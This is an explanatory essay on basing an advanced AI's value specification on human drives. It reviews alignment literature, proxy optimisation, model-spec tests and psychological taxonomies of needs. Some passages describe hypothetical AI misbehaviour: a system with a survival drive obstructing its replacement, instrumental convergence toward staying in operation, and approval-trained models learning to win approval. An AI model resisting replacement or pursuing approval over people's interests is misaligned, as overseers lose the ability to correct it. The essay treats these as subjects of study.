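# Specifying human values for an advanced AI: can survival, reproduction, empathy and meaning serve as the basis?

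## The proposal and the argument for it

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems act as people intend and for people's good. Part of the work is engineering, and part is deciding what the systems should aim at. Suppose a town council puts an AI system in charge of clinic appointments, the housing list, buses and shop licences, and instructs it to look after the residents. This instruction leaves most decisions open. If the system measured its success by the number of deaths, it could improve its results by closing the pubs and banning motorcycles. It could instead measure complaints, average income or answers to a yearly survey, and each measure would lead to different decisions. Somebody has to state what looking after people consists of. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave the reason in remarks that Ma (2026) reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could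 end*. He said that present systems mainly aim to achieve "whatever goal you give them", and that they take people's well-being into account only if the goal includes it.

Some writers have looked to human nature for the values to give an AI. People everywhere try to stay alive, most want children, they feel for one another, and they look for meaning in what they do. If all humans share these drives, they might be a firmer basis for an AI's goals than the opinions of whoever happens to write its instructions or answer a survey. How good the idea is depends a great deal on what survival, reproduction, empathy and meaning are taken to mean.

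### Drive, need, preference and value

A smoker craves a cigarette. She learnt the taste for nicotine, but the craving works through an inborn disposition to seek again whatever brought relief before. An inborn disposition to seek or avoid something is a *drive*, and a person need not have chosen it or approve of it. Her lungs would do better without the smoke. Health is a *need*, because its lack harms her whether or not she wants it. When she buys a packet with money she could have spent on lunch, she shows a *preference*, a ranking of one option above another, which people reveal in choices or state in answers. When a friend asks what she wants for herself, she says that she means to stop, and she can give her reasons. This considered wish expresses a *value*, something a person holds to be worth pursuing or protecting and would defend on reflection.

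The council's system would treat her differently depending on which of these it served. It would keep cigarettes available to satisfy the craving, but it might take them off sale to meet the need, whatever she thought about it. If it went by her purchases, it would order more of her brand, and if it went by her considered wish, it would help her stop. Needs and values can also conflict. Another smoker who knows the risks may judge the pleasure worth a shorter life and defend that judgement.

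Researchers define values differently. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, defines them as systematic preferences, the criteria people use to consistently rank one option above another. By that definition, a woman who has bought a packet of cigarettes a day for thirty years values smoking, even if she regrets it. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, describe values as drivers of individual and shared decisions, a definition broad enough to include her craving. They reviewed 172 papers and found that the definitions of value alignment were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing.

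In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 alignment papers and marked each against a list of questions. They found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, and that 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them. The sample is biased towards the second result, because they drew it from papers that cite four well-known works on training systems from human judgements, a field that normally asks people to compare two answers. Still, preferences and values differ in cases like the smoker's, and a team that records only her purchases will never learn that she wants to stop.

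A *value specification* is a statement, in rules, text, a formula or training data, of what an AI system should pursue or respect. The council could specify its values with a rule against selling tobacco to children, a page of principles, a formula that weighs waiting times against cost, or ten thousand past decisions for the system to learn from. Each of these will leave some cases open, and the council will want a way to settle them that it can defend. An *anchor* is a fixed basis from which designers derive the rest of a specification, or against which they check it. With survival as the anchor, the council could derive a rule about ambulances, or check whether a finished rule threatens anyone's survival. *PapersPlease* (2025) uses human needs in the second way, as a check. The benchmark tests how language models, the systems behind chatbots, rank needs in ethical decisions and whether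 a person's social identity changes the ranking. It sorts the needs into existence, relatedness and growth, following a theory that the psychologist Clayton Alderfer published in 1969.

### What to pursue, and how to make a system pursue it

*Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (Hou and Green, 2023) quotes the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who divides alignment into two problems. The first is the normative problem of deciding which values or principles, if any, an AI should have, and the second is the technical problem of encoding them so that the system reliably acts on them.

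Engineers have several methods for the technical problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, replaces part of the raters' work with a written list of principles. Neither method determines which principles belong on the list or which answers the raters should prefer. The council could therefore write a good account of welfare but get a system that has learnt only to produce cheerful reports, or it could get a system that reliably pursues a bad account.

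"Base the AI on human drives" can be a proposal about the content of the specification, which addresses the normative problem, or about what goes on inside the machine, which addresses the technical problem. The two proposals are easy to confuse.

### Three uses for a drive

On the reading *drives as target*, the AI serves human drives without having them itself. It makes sure that the townspeople eat, stay safe and can raise their children. Survival here means the survival of people, but it could mean different people. A doctor at the clinic would normally mean the patient, while Hou and Green, who put survival first among their foundational values, mean humanity as a group and accept that individuals may die to protect others.

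On the reading *drives as motives*, designers give the AI drives of its own, modelled on human ones. A survival drive would then be a drive to keep running, which would give the system a reason to obstruct the council if the council voted to replace it. This is one argument for choosing care or empathy as the motive and leaving self-preservation out. Leaving it out may not be enough, because of *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek some of the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. If so, even a system with no fear of death would have a reason to stay on, since it cannot run the buses once it is off. Heylighen rejects the claim. He holds that language models have no drive to maintain themselves, and that the argument for convergence assumes a calculation over possible outcomes too large for any physical computer.

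Modest built-in drives already exist. The simulated people in *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design* (2025) act on needs that follow Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, in which hunger and fatigue come before friendship. A function gives the level of an agent's needs at each moment, and a language model helps judge the more subjective ones, such as safety and belonging. These needs are meant to make the agents' behaviour realistic, not to make them look after anybody.

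Drives can also serve as a starting assumption for *value learning*, in which an AI infers what people value from their behaviour, statements or writings. Almost any motive will fit a handful of observations, so a learner that begins with no assumptions needs a very large number of them. In the usual mathematics the system's belief after watching someone act combines two quantities:

P(value | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | value) × P(value)

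The last term is the probability the system assigned beforehand, and knowledge of human drives can supply it. Survival then serves as a hypothesis about people. The town's system starts with the assumption that residents want to live, becomes more confident when it sees them run from a fire, and revises the assumption for a patient who, after long thought, declines another operation. Because the assumption can change, it is not strictly an anchor, which stays fixed. A bad starting assumption can still do damage. A possibility that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, so a system that began certain that everyone wants the longest possible life would have to attribute the patient's refusal to confusion.

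### Proposals from 2016 to 2026

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, proposed that a value-learning system begin from the emotional systems that humans share with other mammals. Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, added that breaking human values into parts would give such a system a better initial model to refine through observation and contact with people. Castiglione Ferrari, in *Survival Egoism* (listed on PhilArchive under 2019), started from the fear that machines would find humans useless and drive them extinct.

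In 2023, Hou and Green applied the idea to the target of alignment, deriving five foundational values from the conditions of human existence. Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio took a very different approach in *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy*, which also appeared in 2023, although its title page is dated 2021. They argued that moral decisions require empathy and that machines should have a version of it modelled on the brain's. Dearnaley's essay *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, which other writers were linking to by December 2025, defines human values as evolved adaptations. Dearnaley offers this definition in place of *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer together.

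In 2026, Heylighen traced values to the survival, growth and reproduction of living things, but denied that language models have such drives, although they absorb human values from human writing. In October of that year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'*, Hinton called for systems that "really care about us", as a mother cares for her child. *Against Coercion* (2026) raises the possibility that an AI could acquire a digital counterpart to the human moral sense from patterns in human data and from deliberate training, provided that its development resembles human evolution in the relevant ways.

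### The argument in five premises

These writers disagree about a good deal, and some of them would reject parts of the full argument. Spelled out, the case for anchoring a value specification in basic drives has five premises:

1. A capable AI needs an explicit account of human values.
2. A few drives, among them survival, reproduction, empathy and the search for meaning, are basic, and all humans share them.
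3. What satisfies those drives is what the AI should promote.
4. Designers, or the AI itself, can read the drives off from people and combine them across people.
5. A specification built on the drives stays right as people and AI systems change.

If all five hold, the specification for an advanced AI should start from the drives. In the town, for example, the council cannot leave "look after" undefined. Its residents disagree about religion, politics and the budget, but they all eat, most of them fear death and love somebody, and they want their lives to have meaning. So the council instructs the system to promote whatever satisfies those drives. The system works out what would satisfy them from clinic records, purchases and conversations, and follows some rule for weighing one household against another. The council expects the same instruction to work in twenty years, when half the residents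 are new and the system has been updated many times.

Premise 3 is a claim about what an AI ought to do, while the other premises are claims about what is true or what can work. The smoker is a hard case for it, because her craving draws on a drive but satisfying it shortens her life. A defender can answer that survival outranks the craving. That may be right, but the defender then needs a separate reason for the ranking, since both come from drives.

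Premises 4 and 5, that values are measurable and static, are common in alignment research beyond the proposals about drives. Smart and colleagues judged that 90 per cent of the papers they reviewed treated values as measurable and 53 per cent treated them as static. The second figure is less reliable, because the two annotators who read each paper agreed only about half the time on whether it treated values as static or changing, compared with 89 per cent of the time on measurability. McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents. Anyone who accepts that definition cannot expect to write the specification once and leave it unchanged.

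A proposal does not need all five premises for every use of drives:

| Premise | Drives as target | Drives as motives | Drives as starting assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Explicit account | Yes | No | Yes, but the AI builds it |
| 2. Basic, shared drives | Yes | For the drive it copies | Roughly |
| 3. Satisfying drives is the goal | Yes | No | No |
| 4. Readable and combinable | Yes | In part | Yes |
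| 5. Stays right over time | Yes | For the AI's own motive | No |

Using the drives as the target relies on every premise of the argument, though it relies somewhat less on premise 5 if the council plans to revise the specification every few years.

Giving the AI these drives as its own motives requires less to be written down. A mother has no written account of what her baby values, and an AI that cared for the townspeople might manage without one. It also need not promote whatever satisfies their drives, since a caring system could help the smoker stop. But it would still have to find out what is good for each resident and choose when two families want the same flat, so much of premise 4 still applies. The care must also last through retraining and any changes the system makes to its own program, a difficulty that Hinton's proposal has to address. And someone has to know how to give the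 system that motive, which none of the five premises covers. IBTimes UK notes that researchers have no established method for making superintelligent systems consistently put human safety first.

Using the drives as a starting assumption requires the least of them. The system ends up promoting whatever it has learnt that people value, and revision is part of the method, so the argument no longer needs premises 3 and 5. If premise 2 is somewhat wrong, the system needs more observations and, if it acts while it learns, will make some mistakes. The argument then depends almost entirely on premise 4. The system can learn about the smoker only from what she does and says, and her purchases at the corner shop conflict with her answer to her friend.

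## Does an AI need an explicit account of human values?

According to premise 1, the town council should write down what it wants beforehand, because it would be unsafe to leave "look after the residents" undefined and trust its system to work out the rest. The best-known warnings on the subject, however, are about people who stated what they wanted but left something out.

### King Midas and the smiling faces

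*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) opens with the legend of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and starved because his food turned to gold as well. The paper describes the wish as an incomplete representation of his desires. It left out his desire to eat, which he had never needed to state.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar point about Hibbard's 2002 proposal that future superintelligent machines should maximise human happiness. As Heylighen recounts, Yudkowsky asked in 2011 how such a machine would judge its success. Happy people tend to smile, so it might count smiling faces, and the most efficient way to raise the count would be to fill the universe with microscopic smileys. Hibbard and others replied that a machine that reduced happiness to smileys would hardly be intelligent. This reply assumes that the machine is trying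 to find out what its makers meant. A machine built to maximise the count could still fill the universe with smileys even if it correctly predicted that this would horrify its makers.

Yudkowsky claims more broadly that human value is too complex for any short statement to capture. Heylighen illustrates the difficulty with shopping. A buyer may care about a product's price, safety, reliability and looks, how sustainably it was made, how much trouble it is to get, and whether she wants to support the shop. Even if she stopped at 24 criteria, she would have to score each product on every one and decide how much each counts. The criteria may also interact, since a low price does little to make up for a car's bad brakes. She also relies on many criteria without being aware of them, so she could not list them.

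In practice, designers give a system a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in that it optimises in place of what they want. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target. Heylighen's examples are schools, where teachers teach to the test, and universities, where counting publications encourages researchers to split their results into fragments. The council would have the same problem if its system optimised the number of complaints. Fewer complaints normally mean happier residents, but the number also falls if nobody can find the complaints form, and optimising the number does not favour making residents happier over hiding the form.

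These examples support premise 1 only in part. They are good reasons to think hard before giving a powerful system a goal, but Midas's wish and the count of smiles were both explicit. If value is as complex as Yudkowsky claimed, even a much more careful list will leave things out, and the council needs to know how bad an omission would be.

### What happens to the goods a list omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell answered this question with a mathematical model. In it, the world has several attributes, and people are better off with more of any of them. Limited resources prevent all of them from rising together indefinitely. A designer gives a system an objective that counts only some of the attributes, and the system then changes the world to score higher on that objective for as long as it can.

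They prove that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because the system can keep trading away whatever remains of it for more of a listed attribute.

The lowest possible level might be bearable, so a second theorem identifies when the loss has no limit. The first condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. For every level of utility *u*, the feasible states with utility of at least *u* must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. This typically holds when each further unit of a good brings less benefit relative to the resources it takes. The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do serious harm. For any outcome, however bad, the system will then eventually produce one at least as bad, provided that the omitted attribute can fall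 low enough. This is true whichever optimisation method the system uses.

A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose the town divides a budget of 100 among food, housing, health care, schools and clean water, and the true value of a division is the sum of the logarithms:

V = ln x₁ + ln x₂ + ln x₃ + ln x₄ + ln x₅, where x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ = 100

The best division gives each good 20. Now suppose that the council forgot to mention water, so the system counts only the other four. It can raise its score by giving each of them 25 and water nothing:

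| Clean water | Each of the other four | System's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 11.98 | 14.98 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 12.45 | 14.76 |
| 1 | 24.75 | 12.84 | 12.84 |
| 0.1 | 24.975 | 12.87 | 10.57 |
| 0.01 | 24.9975 | 12.88 | 8.27 |

As water approaches zero, the score approaches its maximum of 12.88 and true value falls without limit. Most of the damage comes late, when the score is barely rising. For example, cutting water from 1 to 0.01 raises the score by 0.04 and lowers true value by 4.57.

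The council might not notice in time. If the town had started by spending 60 on water and 10 on each of the others, true value would have risen from 13.30 to 14.98 before it began to fall, and the early reports would have been excellent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in their example of a system that recommends content online. Its designers count advertising revenue and engagement quality, but leave out content diversity and community well-being. Overall value rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly.

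The loss is unlimited because the logarithm falls without limit as the amount of water approaches zero. If value were the sum of the square roots of the five amounts instead, forgetting water would lower it from 22.36 to 20 and no further. If value were the sum of the amounts themselves, forgetting water would not change it, since four times 25 is also 100. So the theorem is a serious warning about omitting goods that people cannot do without, but a much weaker one if they would merely miss them.

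### Four drives as the list

A system told to promote only survival, reproduction, empathy and meaning would have a reason to sacrifice anything else that got in the way. For example, it could sacrifice privacy by putting cameras in every bedroom to find residents who had collapsed in the night. Fairness, play and quiet are also missing from the list, so it could sacrifice them too.

A defender can answer that meaning covers these things, because a life under constant observation would lose much of its meaning. If meaning is broad enough, the council's list may omit nothing. But the system needs some way to measure how much meaning people have, such as a yearly questionnaire, and the questionnaire will miss some of what makes their lives meaningful.

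The theorem applies when the list is the system's whole objective, stays fixed and is optimised hard. If a council used the drives only to check plans, for example by rejecting any that would raise the death rate, that would not give the system a reason to spend the whole budget on survival. Even when the list is the objective, there are ways to limit the damage.

One remedy is to cap each good. If the town's system gained nothing from raising any of the four listed goods above 20, it would have no reason to take anything from water. A cap of 24 would leave water with only 4, but true value would still be 14.10. Heylighen cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby for a similar idea, that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within desirable limits. But to set the caps, the council has to know how much of each good is enough. That is easier for housing than for survival, where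 somebody would have to name an acceptable number of deaths.

Designers can also make the system uncertain about the list. Suppose it assigns a 10 per cent probability to water mattering as much as the other goods, and maximises expected value. It then leaves water 2.4 of the 100, and true value is 13.67. With a probability of 1 per cent, it leaves 0.25, and true value is 11.48. This is much better than running the town dry, but it doesn't protect goods that nobody has thought of, because the system must already regard a good as a candidate to protect it.

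A third precaution is to limit how much the system changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the system leaves every unlisted attribute unchanged, any gain on a suitably chosen objective is a real gain. They admit this is hard to arrange, because the unlisted attributes are presumably numerous and unknown. Their alternative is to let people change the objective as the world changes, listing at each stage the attributes they care about most. This guarantees improvement for a while, provided the system wastes nothing, moves slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere with their ability to correct it. Without the assumption that the system wastes nothing, the safest policy in their model is to switch it off immediately.

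With these precautions, an incomplete list can be useful. The council needs only a reasonable first list and a dependable way to correct it, which is less than premise 1 seems to require.

### Values learned from text

*Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) distinguishes explicit ways of giving a system values, such as a utility function or a set of logical rules, from implicit ones, in which the system relies on patterns in data. Midas and the smiling faces are examples of the explicit approach. Language models mostly learn values implicitly, from human writing. Heylighen thinks only the implicit approach can work, because people are unaware of most of their values and so cannot program them. He thinks machines may come to make better decisions than people, but only if people stop programming values explicitly.

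Language models make the old stories of King Midas and the microscopic smileys look dated. A chatbot can explain that a person who turned everything they touched to gold could not eat, and that the smileys would not make anybody happy, even though nobody had to define happiness for it. If the hard part of alignment was getting a machine to understand such things, much of that work is done.

Heylighen goes further and rejects the *orthogonality thesis* for language models. This thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a brilliant machine might aim only to make paperclips. He argues that a mind without values would face endless possibilities and have no way to judge which were relevant, and that language models can focus on what matters because they have absorbed what people care about.

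A good reply is that knowing what people value does not make anyone pursue it. A con artist has to understand his victim's hopes very well to exploit them. The machine in Yudkowsky's example could also have understood happiness and still been dangerous, because of the count it was built to maximise. Similarly, training that rewards answers people like may teach a model to win approval, and a model that understands people's values will be better at winning it.

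Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, doubts that either method can give a guarantee. He thinks nobody can specify an objective completely enough to exclude all harm. He also expects a generally intelligent system to keep learning from its surroundings, so any "factory settings" for good behaviour might fade or the system might discard them. He proposes *bounded alignment* as a more realistic aim. A system meets it if its behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, even if not the best possible, which is roughly the standard people apply to one another.

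Language models are strong evidence against one version of the older worry, that nobody could get a usable picture of human values into a machine. Another version is that a capable machine would act on something other than those values. A model's sensible answer about King Midas is weak evidence for or against this, because a machine with other aims could give the same answer. Heylighen accepts part of this argument. He regards rogue AI as the wrong thing to worry about, but says that people still have to make sure that models apply the ethical values they have learnt.

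Learning from text also leaves the council to decide which values the model should act on. Human writing includes cigarette advertisements, medical advice and memoirs by people who enjoyed smoking and didn't regret it. A model trained on all of it learns what many different people value, and many of those values conflict. Residents can only argue with the council's decision if somebody writes it down.

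### What developers write down

The companies that build the leading models do write down an explicit account of values, mostly in ordinary prose. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, uses the term "AI constitutions" for these long documents, which set out the values, ethics and character a model should have. Developers' employees write most of the text. Anthropic has published a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec. A constitution covers more than the good of the people a model serves. It also describes the model's character, including what its developers want to motivate it, so it is closer to the reading of drives as motives than a list of human goods would be.

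OpenAI combines general values with detailed rules in its Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes this evolving document and the process for changing it. When parts of the Spec conflict, the part with the higher level of authority takes precedence. An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), called human safety and human rights "paramount to OpenAI's mission". OpenAI rearranged the guidance on 29 October 2026. According to the announcement in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the Spec now rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

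None of the five values is a drive. Harm minimisation would cover most threats to survival, and care is close to empathy, though in this list it describes how the model should treat people. Reproduction and meaning have no obvious counterpart. Faithfulness to intent and human agency leave much of the choice of goals to the people using the model. A developer who takes this approach can say a lot about how a system should behave without a complete account of what makes a human life go well.

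The town's council could do the same. It might require the system to tell the smoker the truth, respect her decisions and avoid harming her, but let her decide what she should live for. The council would still have to specify what the system should do when she decides to harm herself.

### Testing the written specifications

If models already understood human values and acted on them, they should easily meet a clear written standard. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations that covered 225 clauses of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking, one of the models tested, graded each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, using the Spec and a short scoring guide. An answer passed if its median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o, the oldest model in the test, passed 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking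 87 per cent.

GPT-5 Thinking also graded its own answers and failed about one in nine. So a model can apply a standard as a judge without always meeting it. Some of the difference may come from the scoring guide, which the model did not have when it answered, and a failed answer does not prove that the model has a hidden goal. The prompts were simple and everyday, and Guo and Wolfe did not weight them by importance, so the pass rates are weak evidence of how a model would behave in difficult or dangerous situations.

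*SpecEval* proposes a similar comparison as a minimum requirement: a developer's model should consistently satisfy the developer's guidelines when another of the developer's models judges it. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that developers should report how well their models comply and explain how they ensure compliance.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) ran a much harder test in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to face the company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its computing costs. They gave more than 300,000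 such requests to twelve models from four companies and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests.

They then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. Three models from different companies judged the answers, and the majority decided. Where the five models disagreed most, all five failed in 9.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.7 per cent where they disagreed little. When five quite different answers all fail, the Spec itself may be at fault. For example, the instruction to assume that users have good intentions often conflicted with the restrictions on dangerous information. If a researcher asks for something that could also help a criminal, the model breaks the first rule by refusing and may break the second by answering.

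The 9.7 per cent figure is rough because it includes answers that the judges found ambiguous, and any two judges agreed only about 68 to 77 per cent of the time. In one case, a parent wanted a home science course without evolution or climate change. One judge passed the proposed course because nothing in it was false, while another failed it for leaving out well-established science. Zhang and colleagues also designed the requests to cause conflict, so the figure doesn't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. Even among the most contested requests, about nine in ten received an acceptable answer from at least one of the five models.

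Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, object that disagreement between models is indirect evidence. The models may differ because of their training, and if they all deal with a contradiction in the same way, there is no disagreement to notice. They therefore examined the text of the Model Spec, in a version that predates the October rewrite. They divided it into 405 rules, each with a condition P that says when it applies and a requirement Q that says what the model must then do. Two rules with the same level of authority are inconsistent if some situation *s* meets both conditions and no response can meet both requirements:

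there is an *s* such that P₁(*s*) and P₂(*s*) hold, but no response satisfies both Q₁(*s*) and Q₂(*s*)

Conflicts between rules at different levels do not count, because the higher-level rule wins. Comparing every pair would have meant more than 80,000 checks, so the researchers sorted the rules by topic into 32 groups and had a language model search each group for conflicts. For each conflict, the model had to describe a concrete situation and show that the surrounding text did not resolve it. It found 13 candidates, five of which the researchers confirmed by hand. In one, a user asks for explanatory comments on code that contains an error, and wants only the code back. One rule forbids changes the user did not ask for, and another requires code that runs.

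Five confirmed conflicts among 405 rules is not many, although the search may have missed others. The number is low partly because the Spec's detailed exceptions and examples settle many cases in which two rules seem to clash. A specification made up of four drives with equal authority would have no such exceptions or examples. Suppose a resident asks the town's system to help her prepare for a hunger strike for a cause she has given her life to. The system would have to try to stop her in order to promote survival, but promoting meaning may well require helping her. The council would have to add a rule about which drive comes first, and when, before the system could answer her.

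## Which human drives are basic?

According to premise 2, survival, reproduction, empathy and the search for meaning are basic, and all humans share them. To test that, the council first has to decide what "basic" means. For example, a resident on hunger strike wants food as badly as anyone who has not eaten for a week, but she judges that her cause matters more. Her hunger is more basic than her cause if "basic" means inborn or urgent, but less basic if it means most important on reflection.

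### Five meanings of "basic"

An *inborn* drive develops without teaching, as a newborn's sucking does. Psychologists also speak of acquired drives, which people learn, but premise 2 is about inborn ones. A *universal* motive appears in every culture, but that does not prove it is inborn. For example, people in every culture cook, but they have to learn how.

A motive is *underived* if people want its object for its own sake. *Winter is coming*, a study of how laypeople think about needs, gives statements about needs the general form "someone needs one thing in order to achieve another." For example, a resident needs the bus to reach the clinic, and the clinic to stay healthy. If she cannot say what she wants health for, her desire for it is probably underived.

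"Basic" can also mean having priority, either as the most *urgent* motive, which takes over when several go unmet, or as the most *important on reflection*, which a person would put first after thinking calmly.

Hunger is inborn and universal, does not derive from any other drive, and can become extremely urgent. In *Family Matters*, Ko, Pick and colleagues describe a 1950 experiment in which men on a starvation diet began to fantasise about food continually. Yet few people would say on reflection that eating is the most important thing in their lives.

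Status is less clearly a basic drive. People care about it to some degree in every country where psychologists have asked, and the desire for it may well be inborn. That desire may also derive from other drives, since rank brings resources and partners, although a person can want respect without thinking of either. Status is rarely as urgent as hunger, though men once fought duels over insults, and few people would call it the most important thing in life.

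Unlike hunger, meaning ranks near the top for many people when they think calmly about what matters to them, but they will postpone the question when they have a more urgent problem, such as a broken leg. It is hard to show that the search for meaning is inborn, because babies don't display it and all adults have grown up in a culture that offers answers. It might also derive from a wish to belong or to be useful.

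Which sense of "basic" matters depends on how the council wants to use the drives. If they are the system's target, they should be universal, so that the residents can agree on them, and important on reflection, so that they are worth promoting. Knowing which drives are urgent helps the system decide what to do first in an emergency. If the drives are only a starting assumption, they just need to be common.

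### Six lists and their methods

William McDougall, a British psychologist, published an influential early list of human instincts in *An Introduction to Social Psychology* in 1908. He paired each main instinct with an emotion, for example flight with fear, pugnacity with anger and the parental instinct with tenderness. He also listed others, such as reproduction, gregariousness and acquisition. He identified instincts mostly by observing people and animals and looking for behaviour that seemed widespread and untaught.

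Other writers could use the same method to reach almost any list they liked. When the sociologist Luther Bernard surveyed the literature in 1924, he found that authors had named thousands of instincts. The explanations also tended to be circular, since someone who said that men fight because of an instinct of pugnacity usually had no evidence for the instinct except the fighting. In 1921, Zing-Yang Kuo had already called on psychologists to give up the concept of instinct, and many of them did during that decade. These criticisms did not prove that people have no inborn drives, but a list of drives is of little use without a test that could rule some candidates out.

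Abraham Maslow's 1943 hierarchy ranks needs by urgency. *Safety Needs Mediate Stressful Events Induced Mental Disorders* lists the five levels, from the bottom up, as bodily needs (such as food and sex), safety, belonging and love, esteem, and self-actualisation (the full use of one's abilities). According to *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives*, the hierarchy describes the order in which people must satisfy their motives. It does not treat esteem as a kind of safety or as derived from it.

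Maslow built the hierarchy from clinical experience and reading, and he allowed for exceptions. He thought that safety could outweigh bodily needs, because people underestimate a need once they have satisfied it. Clayton Alderfer's theory of existence, relatedness and growth loosened the order further by allowing several needs to be active at once, as *When the Going Gets Challenging* explains. Louis Tay and Ed Diener tested the order in *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011), with survey data from 123 countries. Their results suggest that Maslow's list of needs holds up better than his ranking. People whose needs were met tended to report better lives, but the order in which they met them made little difference. People short of food, for example, still benefited from having friends.

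Douglas Kenrick and colleagues redesigned Maslow's hierarchy of needs in *Renovating the Pyramid of Needs* (2010). They kept bodily needs, self-protection, affiliation and esteem, removed self-actualisation, and put three reproductive motives at the top: finding a mate, keeping a mate and, highest of all, parenting. They asked which recurring problem each motive would have solved for human ancestors, and when in life it appears. Painting and composing, which Maslow would have counted as self-actualisation, may win an artist status and partners. Parenting is at the top because it comes late in development and contributes directly to reproductive success. Its position does not mean that people find it the most important part of life.

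Ko and colleagues report some evidence for removing self-actualisation. In one study, 565 people described what they would be doing if they were realising their full potential, then rated how much their answer reflected each of several social motives. They rated status highest. This evidence is weaker than it looks because people could rate only the motives on the researchers' list, so someone who wanted to write a symphony out of love for music would have had no way to record that motive.

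Evolutionary reasoning has led people to different lists of basic drives. *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives* describes one by Daphne Bugental that has five domains: attachment, group membership, mating, reciprocity between equals, and power between unequals. Reciprocity is close to fairness, which has no level of its own in Kenrick's pyramid.

Jaak Panksepp looked for basic emotions in the brain. Sarma and Hay list the seven systems that he and Lucy Biven described in mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Seeking drives exploration and enables the other systems, as when a mother searches for food for her young. Panic or grief is the distress of separation, which pushes young animals back towards their carers. Panksepp treated hunger and thirst separately, as bodily feelings. Much of his evidence came from experiments in which electrically stimulating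 the same deep brain regions produced similar behaviour in different species, a far better test of whether something is inborn than McDougall had.

Researchers have located the play system less precisely than the other six of Panksepp's seven systems. Critics also dispute what the experiments show. Joseph LeDoux argued that a circuit for defensive behaviour is not necessarily a circuit for the feeling of fear, and Lisa Feldman Barrett doubts that each emotion has a dedicated circuit. Even if Panksepp was right, the seven systems are not a list of human values. Sarma and Hay hold that human values also include human cognition and several thousand years of cultural history.

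In self-determination theory, Edward Deci and Richard Ryan propose three psychological needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness. They count something as a need if people do worse without it, even when those people say they don't want it. Beiwen Chen, Maarten Vansteenkiste and colleagues applied this test in 2015 to 1,051 young people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. Those who reported more satisfaction of the three needs also reported greater well-being, regardless of how much they valued those needs. The study was correlational, so happier people may simply have rated their relationships and freedom more favorably.

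Shalom Schwartz studied values, the things people defend on reflection. He reasoned that every society has to deal with bodily needs, coordination between people and the survival of groups, and derived ten values from these requirements: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. He asked people in many countries to rate how important each item on a long list was as a guiding principle in their lives, and checked whether the items grouped as the theory predicted. He considered an eleventh value, spirituality, whose goal was to find meaning, but left it out because its items did not group consistently across cultures.

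Engineers already build on Schwartz's list of ten values. In *VISA*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained one program to score a chatbot's answers on these values and another to rewrite answers towards a chosen profile. A team using such a tool can ask for more benevolence or less conformity, but it cannot directly ask for more meaning, because meaning is not on the list.

| List | Survival | Reproduction | Empathy | Meaning | What it adds |
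|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDougall | Flight, with fear | Reproduction, parental instinct | Tenderness of the parental instinct | No | Curiosity, pugnacity, acquisition |
| Maslow | Bodily needs, safety | Sex, as a bodily need | Love and belonging | Self-actualisation comes closest | Esteem |
| Panksepp | Fear, and seeking in part | Lust, care | Care | No | Play, rage |
| Self-determination theory | No | No | Relatedness | No | Autonomy, competence |
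| Schwartz | Security | No | Benevolence, universalism | Considered and left out | Autonomy (as self-direction), fairness (in universalism), power, tradition |
| Kenrick and colleagues | Bodily needs, self-protection | Finding and keeping a mate, parenting | Affiliation, parenting | No | Status |

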